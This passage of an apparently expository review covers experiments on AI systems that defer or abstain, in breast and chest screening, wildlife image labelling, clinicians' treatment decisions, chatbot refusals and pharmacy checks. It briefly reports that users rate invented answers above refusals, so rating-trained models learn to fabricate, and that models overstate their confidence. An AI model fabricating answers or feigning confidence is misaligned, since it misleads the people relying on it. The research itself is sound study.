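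The tuberculosis test used five commercial AI products and chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, half for setting up CoDoC and half for testing it. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the products without a significant loss of sensitivity. The other two were already much better than the radiologists, and CoDoC did not improve on them significantly. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC use up to ten separate score intervals and chose those intervals using the test cases. This gave CoDoC an unfair advantage, but CoDoC still barely improved on those two products. No rule based only on the products' scores could have helped much, because the radiologists did better at too few of those scores.

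For the fourth row, the researchers moved the first mammography AI to a US screening centre whose patients were new to it. The AI became less accurate, so CoDoC deferred more of the cases where clinicians were more reliable. The table shows the result after the researchers adapted CoDoC with 8,783 local cases, but CoDoC still outperformed both the AI and the clinicians when they used only 40. This makes it practical for a hospital that can't retrain its AI. However, only 1.6% of the local cases were cancers, so 40 cases picked at random would usually include one cancer or none. A hospital would probably have to pick cases with known cancers.

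CoDoC also improved sensitivity or specificity for every UK reader whose decisions it had not been trained on. It worked less well for women over 70, for whom the AI raised many more false alarms than the readers did. CoDoC deferred more of these women's mammograms but did not fully match the readers' specificity.

Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the work as purely theoretical, because it used only historical data. No clinician received a case from CoDoC.

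### Newer tests in breast screening

A Dutch study from 2025 also simulated deferral using past decisions. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, the researchers took 41,469 mammograms from 15,522 women, set the thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half. The simulation used the AI's decision unless the AI was uncertain, in which case it used the recorded decisions of two radiologists. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) reports that this would have cut radiologists' work by 38%, with similar rates of recall and cancer detection.

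A trial in Córdoba, Spain, published in 2026, tested a related system on 31,301 women as they came for screening. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI cleared about two-thirds of the exams as low-risk, and radiologists read the rest with the AI's support. According to the abstract, reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer, the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But the recall rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more recalls for each additional cancer found. That increase was too large to meet the trial's standard for being no worse.

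The same group had earlier simulated AI triage on 15,987 past exams. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography, DBT workload for radiologists?* reports that more than 70% of exams would have needed no radiologist, with no loss of sensitivity. The simulated workload reduction was roughly accurate, but clearing exams almost certainly doesn't explain the later rise in detection. An exam that the AI clears can't add a detected cancer, so the extra cancers must have been found in exams that radiologists still read. The AI's support probably changed the radiologists' decisions, which the simulation couldn't show because it used decisions recorded before the AI was introduced.

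### Why a simulation can miss a drop in human accuracy

A simulation reuses the decisions clinicians made unaided, so in the 1,000-case example it gives 770 + 150 = 920 right answers no matter how clinicians would react to being handed the cases.

Suppose that being handed a case makes clinicians less accurate, and they get only 124 of the 200 right. The combination then gets 770 + 124 = 894 right, or 89.4%, which is worse than the 90.0% the AI gets alone. Deferral stops helping once the number clinicians get right falls from 150 to 130. Their accuracy could also rise, since they would have fewer cases and more time for each. If they got 160 right, the combination would reach 93.0%.

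More historical data would not fix the simulation, because the data contain no decisions that clinicians made after the system deferred to them. With 200 past decisions, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy without deferral is about 69% to 81%, which already excludes the 62% they achieve when the system hands them the cases. With 20,000, the interval would narrow to within a percentage point of 75%.

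One reason to expect a difference is that deferral changes the mix of cases a person sees. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, applied three deferral methods to chest X-rays, 3% of which belonged to the rarer of two classes. The methods deferred a tenth of all X-rays but 38% to 48% of those in the rarer class. The researchers then had 226 online participants sort deferred images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Accuracy on smooth galaxies was 72% when they made up half of the images and 62% when they made up nine-tenths. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people who had given the same answer many times in a row began to doubt it. Clinicians may be less affected than lay people sorting galaxies, but participants' accuracy on the same images depended on which others they saw, and a simulation doesn't allow for that.

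A simulation can also miss what is lost when no person looks at a case. A radiologist checking a chest X-ray for tuberculosis may notice another disease that an AI built only for tuberculosis wouldn't report. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't account for this.

To measure how deferral affects people, an experiment must have them decide comparable cases with and without the handover. Bondi and colleagues ran such an experiment with lay volunteers, and Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians.

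## How lay users decide when the system withholds its answer

Bondi and colleagues tested deferral with photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten such images contain no animal, because wind or heat sets off the camera. In the rest, the animals can be distant, camouflaged or partly out of frame. An AI system sorted about 150,000 images into "animal" and "no animal" and deferred 1,297 of them. The researchers then asked 198 people recruited online to judge 80 of the deferred images, chosen so that the AI's own prediction was right for half.

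Each participant saw 20 images with each of four messages, and did not know that the AI had deferred every image.

| Message shown with the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the AI | 58.4% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction, such as "AI model predicts no animal present" | about 56.5% |
| Both the deferral and the prediction | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from the published averages. A coin toss would be right half the time, so the images were hard for everyone. Participants did 3.5 percentage points better when they knew only that the AI had deferred than when they knew nothing about it. A simulation that reused their unaided decisions would therefore have underestimated their accuracy. Bondi and colleagues think that participants took the message as a sign that the image was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not record how long people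 spent on each image, so this remains a guess. The gain is also small, and would come to about 45 more correct labels over all 1,297 deferred images.

Two experts who worked with the Serengeti images took the same test, and both did better when they knew the system had deferred. Otherwise, the messages affected them slightly differently than they affected the lay participants. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the exact pattern they found to hold for other datasets or levels of expertise.

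### Why wrong predictions did more damage

Compared with no message, showing the prediction alone raised participants' accuracy by 5.1 points on images the AI had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on images it had misclassified. With the prediction alone, participants were right on only 41.9% of the misclassified images, well below chance, while their accuracy with the other three messages averaged 50.6%.

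Bondi and colleagues explain the imbalance by noting that people and the AI tend to fail on the same images. When the AI was right, about two-thirds of the participants' unaided answers already agreed with it, so its prediction could improve only the remaining third. When the AI was wrong, only about half of the unaided answers agreed with it, so the other half could change for the worse. Wrong predictions did more damage because there were more right answers for them to change. The share of disagreeing answers that changed was similar in both cases, roughly 15% when the AI was right and 17% when it was wrong.

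People also followed the prediction more when they were less confident. Seeing it raised their agreement with the AI by 11.6 points on images they were unsure about and by 4.5 points on the others. Deferral makes this tendency worse, because systems often defer cases that people also find hard.

If right and wrong predictions had these same effects in a different mix of images, showing the prediction would be better than showing nothing only when the AI was right more than 63% of the time. Across all the deferred images it was right 57.7% of the time, so withholding the prediction was slightly better.

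### When a doubtful suggestion is worth showing

A labelling experiment gives a higher break-even point. Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, used phrases that shoppers had written about a laptop or jacket they wanted. The 108 participants in the analysis had to say which product each phrase described, with suggestions from a simulated program. Twenty phrases were clear, and ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand".

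The program always gave the right label for the clear phrases. For the ambiguous ones, it gave one group the right label, a second the wrong label and a third no label.

| Program's behaviour on ambiguous phrases | Participants' accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| Right suggestion | 76% |
| No suggestion | 69% |
| Wrong suggestion | 42% |

Compared with no suggestion, a right suggestion gained 7 points, which was not statistically significant, and a wrong one lost 27. If these effects held for a program that gave both right and wrong suggestions, it would need to be right on about 79% of the ambiguous phrases before showing its suggestions beat withholding them. The estimate is rough, partly because people might trust a program less after seeing more of its mistakes. Still, a program would rarely be that accurate on the phrases it found most ambiguous.

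Many participants were unaware of the effect. When the researchers asked how the suggestions had influenced them, 56% of those who had received wrong suggestions and 47% of those who had received right ones said they had not been influenced at all. Warning people to use their own judgement may therefore do little, since many believe they already do.

Chow's rule requires the designer to set a penalty for abstaining, and experiments like these can help to estimate it. The penalty depends on how well people decide with the model's answer compared with how well they decide without it, so the threshold can be well above or below the one that minimises the model's own errors.

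### How AI answers replace "I don't know"

In both experiments, participants had to choose a label. Outside the laboratory, people can also decline to answer, which protects them from acting on a bad guess. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured how access to an AI affects whether people decline to answer, in five experiments with 3,132 participants.

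Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always write "I don't know". Some could also get an answer from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got almost all of these questions wrong. The researchers chose the questions for that reason, because following good advice is sensible and wouldn't show whether people give up their own judgement too easily.

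In the first experiment, participants queried the model live. The next three used recorded wrong answers, which participants could ask to see. The last experiment displayed those answers automatically. In three experiments, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The table gives the share of all questions.

| Experiment | Payment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
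|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b, recorded answers | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, recorded answers | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, recorded answers | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, recorded answers | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, recorded answers | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

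Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" in every comparison. It also made people less accurate. Without payment, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% across the three experiments that reported it, so the AI must have replaced some answers that people would have got right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. In experiment 2, the only one to measure confidence, access to the AI raised average confidence without payment from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

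Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. In experiment 3, they consulted the AI on an average of 4.53 of the six questions when they were paid for accuracy and 5.27 when they were not. In all three experiments with payment, it raised the share of right answers among people with the AI by 5 to 8 percentage points. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would also make people say "I don't know" more often, but that this increase would be smaller among people with the AI. Some comparisons showed an increase, but none showed a smaller one among people with the AI, since payment had a similar, small effect on both groups.

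Under the payment rule, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and writing "I don't know" loses nothing. Participants in experiment 3 who had the AI and were paid got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, which comes to an average loss of about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without the AI.

The experiments don't show how people behave when the AI is usually right. It would then be reasonable for the AI to say "I don't know" less often, and a few wrong answers might be acceptable. Newer models would also have misled participants less. Marcoccia and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives, but often answered the others correctly. The AI in these experiments also never abstained, so the closest comparison is with people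 who had no AI. However, the Serengeti experiment suggests that telling people the AI has withheld its answer can itself change how they decide. The results do support withholding answers that are probably wrong, because such answers also remove a person's own hesitation.

### Whether people accept later advice

Abstention might also change how people treat the answers a system does give. They could see abstention as a sign of care and trust those answers more, or they could lose patience with the system. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, using personal finance decisions such as how to invest a retirement account. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good.

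Each of the 455 participants in the analysis made eight decisions. They chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. The AI gave one group advice every time but withheld it from the other group on two decisions, chosen at random from the third to the sixth, when the screen read "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

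| | AI always advised | AI had abstained twice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The roughly 25% of participants who rated their own financial skill highest, the self-rated experts, accepted the later advice more often if the AI had abstained earlier. The others accepted it somewhat less often, but that drop was not statistically significant. In the main test, which compared the two groups, the effect of abstention was about 19 percentage points more favourable for self-rated experts after adjustment for factors such as initial confidence (p = 0.014). This difference remained significant when the researchers used the full range of ratings instead of a cut-off, but not when they used a lower cut-off to define experts. Actual accuracy on the earlier decisions did not predict who would respond well to abstention,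 so people's belief in their own skill seems to matter more than their actual skill.

Abstention appears to have prevented a decline in acceptance of advice rather than increased it. Among self-rated experts whose first choice was wrong, acceptance started at similar levels in both groups, 57% with constant advice and 61% with abstention. It later fell to 41% with constant advice but was 67% after the AI had abstained. The similar starting levels also make it less likely that the later difference came from the instructions, which had told the abstention group that the AI would advise only when its advice was highly valuable.

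Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that experts tire of weighing each recommendation against their own view. After making their decisions, participants rated how mentally demanding it had been to understand the AI and judge when to rely on it. Self-rated experts gave an average of 2.64 out of 5 with constant advice and 2.14 with abstention, while the others gave 2.81 in both cases. But lower mental burden accounted for only about 2.3 points of the 15-point rise in acceptance among the experts. Because the ratings came after the decisions, people who had ignored the advice might also have remembered it as more tiresome.

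The comparison group's experience may be another explanation. The AI did not abstain for that group, and it twice recommended switching to the other good option even if people had already chosen well. They had about three disagreements with the AI in the first six decisions, compared with one in the abstention group. A confident user might find such advice annoying. Wolczynski and colleagues found no link between the number of disagreements and later acceptance, but they could check only 55 self-rated experts.

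The advice was always correct, and the AI abstained at random, so every abstention withheld advice that was at least harmless and often useful. The table shows how much the abstentions worsened people's final choices.

| Share of final choices that were good | Decisions 3–6, always advised | Decisions 3–6, two without advice | Decisions 7–8, always advised before | Decisions 7–8, after abstention |
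|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 85% | 82% | 78% | 87% |
| Everyone else | 93% | 84% | 90% | 85% |
| All participants | 91% | 83% | 87% | 86% |

Over these six decisions, the self-rated experts made about five good choices whether or not the system could abstain. Everyone else made 5.5 when it always gave advice and 5.1 when it could abstain. The experts' improvement on the last two decisions is partly due to a better start, because 71% of their first choices were good in the abstention group, compared with 65% in the constant-advice group. An exploratory test that adjusted for this still found that abstention had a more favourable effect on the experts' accuracy than on other people's.

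A real system would abstain when its advice was doubtful, which should reduce the loss and might even turn it into a gain. But it would also sometimes give bad advice, and accepting more of that would be harmful. The experiment could not measure that harm because it included no bad advice.

### How people rate a system that abstains

In the labelling experiment, participants rated the program that sometimes declined to answer about as competent as the one that gave only correct suggestions (5.58 versus 5.75 on a seven-point scale). The difference could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated the two programs similarly for trustworthiness and overall performance.

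This result is less reassuring than it seems, because participants gave the same competence rating, 5.75, to the program that made wrong suggestions on a third of the phrases. Nobody told them which answers were right, so they had little basis for judging competence. A few abstentions did not hurt the abstaining program's image, but people also gave it no credit for avoiding errors they could not see.

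People were much less forgiving of a chatbot that refused to answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 participants responses to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The chatbot refused zero, two or four of the questions, depending on the participant's group, and its answers were a mix of true and invented ones. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

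Lay users were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred invented answers to refusals even though they rated the invented answers as less accurate than the true ones. The gap in satisfaction between true and invented answers was about 0.75 points, while the gap between an answer of either kind and a refusal was about 1.9. A model trained on such ratings would learn to make up an answer rather than abstain.

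Participants who had seen the chatbot refuse did not rate its other answers as more accurate than did participants who had never seen it refuse. Wolczynski and colleagues likewise found no sign that abstention raised self-rated experts' confidence in the AI's later advice. Users in these two experiments did not seem to treat abstention as evidence that the system's other answers were more reliable.

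The two rating studies differ in how much an abstention inconveniences the user. A person labelling a phrase can read it and decide without help, whereas a person who gets no answer from a chatbot may have to start again elsewhere. Nahar and colleagues measured only opinions, so their results don't show whether people would make better decisions after a refusal than after an invented answer, though the film experiments suggest that they would.

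### The wording of the message

The experiments worded abstentions quite differently. The Serengeti participants read that the model had deferred, which suggests that the case is difficult and is now theirs to decide. The finance participants read that no advice was available, which they might have taken for a fault if the instructions had not explained it. Participants in the labelling experiment read in the instructions that the software had not reached a final decision on some phrases.

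Nahar and colleagues compared a bare refusal, "I'm unable to answer that question", with a version that added a reason. The reason was either that the chatbot had not found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

| Refusals among 18 responses | Satisfaction without a reason | Satisfaction with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for refusing improved the rating when refusals were rare, though it stayed well below the middle of the scale. With four refusals, the improvement was small and not significant. It made no difference which of the two reasons the chatbot gave. Even when the chatbot refused only twice and gave reasons, average satisfaction over the whole session was slightly lower than with a chatbot that never refused (3.21 compared with 3.38).

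The responses also varied with temperament. People who strongly prefer definite answers to ambiguity gave lower overall ratings to chatbots that declined to answer. They were also worse at telling true answers from invented ones, so abstention would protect them more than most users.

Of these experiments, only the one by Bondi and colleagues varied what people read about the same deferred cases and measured their accuracy. No study has tested whether giving a reason such as "conflicting information" leads to better decisions, for example by prompting people to look at the evidence on both sides.

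### Giving the answer with a warning

A system can also show a doubtful answer and label it as doubtful. How much this reduces reliance depends heavily on the wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer in 4% of cases when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and in 96% when it began "I am certain it's". Even similar phrases could have quite different effects, with reliance at 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's".

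A strong expression of doubt therefore works almost like abstention, except that the user still has the answer, which can be useful if they can check it. A weaker phrase partly reduces reliance, which is appropriate only if the phrase matches the model's real chance of being right. Earlier experiments on stated confidence showed that models often express more confidence than their accuracy justifies.

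In the Serengeti experiment, people were more accurate when the message gave only the deferral (61.9%) than when it also gave the prediction (about 59%). The warning did remove most of the harm from wrong predictions, since accuracy on those images returned to about chance.

Relying less on the system doesn't necessarily lead people to more right answers, because someone who rejects a doubtful answer still has to find a better one. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants answered difficult medical questions with help from a language model. They were right 65.7% of the time when the system showed no information about its uncertainty, and between 61.7% and 64.8% of the time with three different displays of uncertainty. None of the differences was significant. The paper suggests that the model's uncertainty estimates were overconfident and that some participants found the questions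 too hard even after checking. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the final answers, but got only half of them right.

### Offering several possible answers

A system that is unsure of its answer can show a short list of possible answers instead. Conformal prediction, described earlier, produces a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) tested such sets on people classifying small photographs into 100 categories.

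In their first experiment, 15 people saw the model's best guess for each of 18 images, and another 15 saw a set of labels meant to include the right one 90% of the time. The researchers included six images for which the best guess was wrong but the set contained the right label, which should have favoured the sets. Yet both groups were right 76% of the time. People who saw the sets rated their trust in the model at 8.0 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for those who saw single guesses. With only 30 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in accuracy, but it gives no reason to think the extra trust was justified.

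Long sets are also hard to use. One common method produced more than 15 labels for a fifth of the images. Babbar and colleagues therefore combined sets with deferral. Their system passes some images to the person with no suggestion, and it uses only the remaining images to set the cut-off for including a label. Because the remaining images are easier for the model, their sets need fewer labels to meet the same guarantee. Deferring a fifth of the images reduced the average set from 3.75 labels to 2.36.

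They compared this system with ordinary sets in a second experiment, in which 60 people each identified 15 images.

| | Sets for every image | Smaller sets, with 3 images deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 15 images | 67% | 76% |
| Accuracy on the 12 images with sets in both groups | 81% | 88% |
| Usefulness, out of 10 | 6.3 | 7.9 |

The nine-point overall gain in accuracy was significant, but the seven-point gain on the 12 images that both systems answered was only borderline significant. Those 12 images account for more than half of the overall gain, so shorter sets may have helped at least as much as deferral.

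The researchers chose the three deferred images because the ordinary set for each did not contain the right label. People who saw those sets picked one of the wrong labels 93% of the time. People who received no suggestion were right on only about 28% of these images, but this was still more than twice the rate of those who saw the sets. In ordinary use, a system would also defer some images for which its set contained the right label, and withholding those sets would lower accuracy somewhat. The experiment included no such images, so it measured the benefit of deferring when the model is wrong but not this loss.

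## How clinicians decide when the system withholds its answer

Lay volunteers sorting wildlife photographs were slightly more accurate when they knew the AI had deferred. Clinicians have more training and more at stake, and a medical AI may withhold only part of its output, such as one diagnosis out of three. Jabbour and colleagues ran what appears to be the only experiment to measure practising clinicians' decisions without AI, with wrong AI predictions shown, and with those predictions withheld. Withholding them prevented unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still left more sick patients untreated than when they worked without AI.

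### Nine patients with acute respiratory failure

The 259 participants worked in nine US states, and about 95% of them practised hospital medicine. In an online survey, each reviewed nine of 45 real patients admitted with acute respiratory failure. At least four physicians had independently examined each patient's records to determine whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. Participants rated the likelihood of each condition and then decided separately whether to give each of the three standard treatments, which were antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

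Participants judged the first three patients alone. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 participants to see all the AI's scores and 134 to see a version that replaced unreliable scores with "the model defers to you". Three of these six patients had at least one unreliable score.

The AI produced 135 scores, three for each patient. The researchers compared them with the true diagnoses and marked 28 as unreliable. Only about three of those 28 were right. The main results cover these 28 diagnoses and rest on roughly 460 to 490 decisions in each condition.

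### Fewer false alarms, more missed patients

The first version of the paper, from 2025, focused on diagnoses. A later revision refitted the statistical models and focused on treatments, since treatments are what affect patients. The diagnostic results in the table come from the first version, and the treatment results come from the revision. A false positive is a patient whom the clinician diagnosed with or treated for a condition the patient did not have.

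| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: accuracy | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Diagnosis: false positives | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Diagnosis: missed patients | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Treatment: accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment: false positives | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment: missed patients | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 points for diagnosis and 12 for treatment. Withholding them recovered most of the loss for diagnosis but less than half for treatment. Diagnostic accuracy was slightly lower in the refitted models, at 63%, 53% and 62%, but followed the same pattern.

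The 2025 version reported an 18% relative increase in missed diagnoses. The rate rose from 39% to 46%, or seven percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Missed treatments rose from 31% to 42%, an increase of 11 points, or 35% in relative terms, which was statistically significant. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical AI, cites the experiment as showing that clinicians miss more diagnoses and treatments when a model abstains, without separating the two results. Even the treatment result needs replication, because the researchers had named diagnostic accuracy as their primary outcome in advance.

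The comparison with no AI is also weakened because everyone completed the three cases without AI first, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the survey could account for part of any change. Only the comparison between the two groups that had AI was randomized. There, withholding wrong predictions cut unnecessary treatments from 55% to 41% but barely changed missed treatments, at 41% and 42%. The researchers tested each group only against the no-AI baseline, so they don't report how likely it is that these differences arose by chance.

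The AI was more accurate overall than the 28 unreliable scores suggest. It was right about 91% of the time on the other 107, which both groups saw. On those, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw every score and 83% in the group with deferral. Weighting the two sets by size gives an accuracy of about 73% for clinicians alone, 75% with every score shown and 77% with deferral. The AI alone would have been right about 74% of the time. More than half of the gap between 75% and 77% comes from scores that both groups saw, so that part is probably chance. Withholding the unreliable scores accounts for about one point.

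### Why clinicians may have missed more patients

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the AI withholding its answer as a sign that the condition was absent. They had tried to prevent this by requiring participants in the deferral group to choose the correct meaning of the message before continuing, which was that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". But choosing the right meaning once doesn't guarantee that people will apply it when working through a case.

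The error rates partly support this explanation. When the AI wrongly scored a condition as unlikely, clinicians failed to treat 41% of the patients who had it. When the AI withheld the score, they failed to treat 42%, as if they had taken the deferral message to mean "unlikely" too.

If clinicians took silence for a "no", they should also have raised fewer false alarms, and they should have been just as able to tell patients with a condition from patients without it. The diagnoses fit this well. Without AI, clinicians diagnosed a condition in 61% of the patients who had it and 27% of those who did not, a gap of 34 points. With deferral, the figures were 54% and 21%, a gap of 33. For treatment, however, the gap shrank from 29 points to 17, because clinicians treated fewer patients who needed it and no fewer who did not. A lean towards "no" can't explain that on its own, although the estimates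 are uncertain enough that they could differ by chance.

The researchers also suggest availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. The 23 patients with unreliable scores had 69 scores between them, and 41 of these stayed on screen. A clinician who saw a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia might have settled on heart failure and stopped looking. This would help explain why the volunteers in the wildlife experiment, who had no other prediction to look at, did better after a deferral. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, and Jabbour and colleagues did not measure what their participants paid attention to. Withholding all three scores for some patients would test this explanation directly.

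Participants also found the cases harder when the AI deferred. On a four-point scale, their average difficulty rating was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with wrong predictions shown and 1.27 with deferral. The increase is small and doesn't match the pattern of errors. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, like the others, rated cases as harder after a deferral, but they missed hardly any more treatments.

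### Differences in training and experience

The researchers also compared physicians with physician assistants and nurse practitioners, whose medical training is shorter, and compared participants who had used a clinical decision support tool with those who had not. The table covers treatment decisions on the 28 unreliable diagnoses.

| Group | Accuracy, no AI | Accuracy, wrong predictions shown | Accuracy, predictions withheld | Missed, no AI | Missed, predictions withheld |
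|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (191) | 62% | 52% | 54% | 32% | 43% |
| Physician assistants and nurse practitioners (66) | 66% | 48% | 61% | 31% | 41% |
| Had used decision support (78) | 61% | 52% | 61% | 35% | 37% |
| Had not (181) | 64% | 52% | 55% | 30% | 43% |

Wrong predictions harmed the physician assistants and nurse practitioners more than the physicians. When the system withheld those predictions, the physician assistants and nurse practitioners recovered 13 points and the physicians recovered 2. Both groups missed treatments about 10 points more often with deferral than without AI, so the physicians' longer training did not protect them from that error.

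Previous use of decision support made a bigger difference. Missed treatments rose by 2 points among people who had used such tools and by 13 among those who had not. Experience may teach clinicians what a missing score means. But the experienced participants were also older and more likely to be men and physicians. The survey question also covered decision support in general, which can be as simple as an automatic drug-interaction alert. The groups were too small for formal comparisons, and the researchers did not test these differences for significance.

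### When a missed patient is five times as bad as a false alarm

Accuracy counts a missed patient and a false alarm equally. But Jabbour and colleagues argue that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure, and cite a review of delayed antibiotics in severe bacterial infections. Suppose the penalty is 5 for a missed patient and 1 for a false alarm, as in the earlier pneumonia example.

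In 1,000 decisions about a condition that 10% of the patients have, clinicians without AI miss 39 of the 100 patients with the condition (39%) and wrongly diagnose 243 of the other 900 (27%). With deferral, they miss 46 and wrongly diagnose 189. If a missed patient counts five times as much as a false alarm, deferral is slightly better, with a total penalty of 419 rather than 438. If half the patients have the condition, at the same error rates, deferral adds 35 missed patients and removes only 30 false alarms, so the total rises from 1,110 to 1,255.

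| Decision | Patients with the condition | Penalty, no AI | Penalty, wrong predictions shown | Penalty, predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 10% | 438 | 607 | 419 |
| Diagnosis | 50% | 1,110 | 1,315 | 1,255 |
| Treatment | 10% | 515 | 700 | 579 |
| Treatment | 50% | 975 | 1,300 | 1,255 |

For diagnosis, deferral is better than no AI only when fewer than about 15% of patients have the condition. In the data used to set the AI's cut-offs, 31% of patients had pneumonia, 22% heart failure and 8% COPD. If the rates were similar among deferred cases, deferral would increase the penalty for pneumonia and heart failure and slightly reduce it for COPD. For treatment, deferral is worse than no AI however common the condition is, because it led clinicians to miss more patients without reducing false alarms.

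Withholding a wrong prediction is still better than showing it at both disease rates in the table. The advantage nearly disappears for treatment at a 50% disease rate, where it is 45 points out of 1,300, because withholding mainly prevents false alarms and fewer patients are free of the disease. These totals all depend on clinicians' error rates staying the same at other disease rates, which nobody has checked.

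### What a real system would withhold

The researchers used the correct answers to choose which scores to withhold, so that they could study clinicians' reactions separately from the quality of the deferral rule. A system in clinical use has only a confidence score, and it would withhold many correct predictions.

Withholding a wrong prediction raised treatment accuracy by 5 points compared with showing it. Showing mostly right predictions raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points compared with no AI. As a rough estimate, withholding therefore improves accuracy only when at least half of the withheld predictions are wrong, assuming clinicians decide deferred cases as well as they would without AI. But a well-calibrated model's yes-or-no answers are right at least half the time, even in its most doubtful cases, so a real system might gain little or no accuracy from deferring. The rise in missed treatments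 also suggests that clinicians would do worse on deferred cases than this estimate assumes.

Confidence scores can also fail on this kind of task. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, 2026), models had to identify several conditions at once from intensive-care records and X-rays. Deferring uncertain predictions could substantially degrade performance, even in models that scored well on standard measures. The study involved no clinicians, and nobody has yet tested how clinicians respond to a deferral rule that makes realistic mistakes.

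The study was also an online survey of about 20 minutes, without the pressures of a ward. Participants saw only six patients with AI help and learned about the deferral message from an example of objects in a street photograph. Jabbour and colleagues think that training clinicians to still consider a deferred condition could reduce the missed treatments.

### Showing clinicians the AI's doubt

In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested a display of the AI's uncertainty on 30 pharmacists. Each pharmacist checked whether the pills in a photographed bottle matched the prescription, 100 times alone and 100 times with AI advice. With the advice, half of them saw only the AI's assessment of whether features such as the pill's colour and imprint matched. The other half also saw a chart of the AI's predicted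 probabilities. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| Situation | No AI | AI advice alone | AI advice with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI rejects them | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI approves them | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, AI approves them | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, AI rejects them | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All checks | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

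Lester and colleagues conclude that the probabilities acted as a safeguard when the AI approved the wrong pills. The evidence for this is weak because each pharmacist saw only two such cases. The rates of 83.3% and 76.7% represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30.

A clearer disadvantage of the probabilities was that pharmacists rejected more bottles that the AI had correctly approved. Dispensing errors affect about 1.5% of prescriptions, so 10,000 prescriptions would include about 150 errors. If the AI's advice were always right, the probabilities would help pharmacists catch about 6 more of these errors but lead them to reject about 500 more correct bottles. That is roughly 78 needless second checks for each extra error caught. This might be worthwhile for a dangerous drug, but not if a missed error were only five times as bad as a needless check. Pharmacists might also behave differently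 in a real pharmacy, because 24% of the bottles in the experiment held the wrong pills.

Showing the AI's confidence as a percentage did not protect radiographers from wrong advice either. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave students and qualified radiographers heatmaps and an AI diagnosis with a percentage confidence for bone X-rays. The feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong or when students were reading abnormal images.

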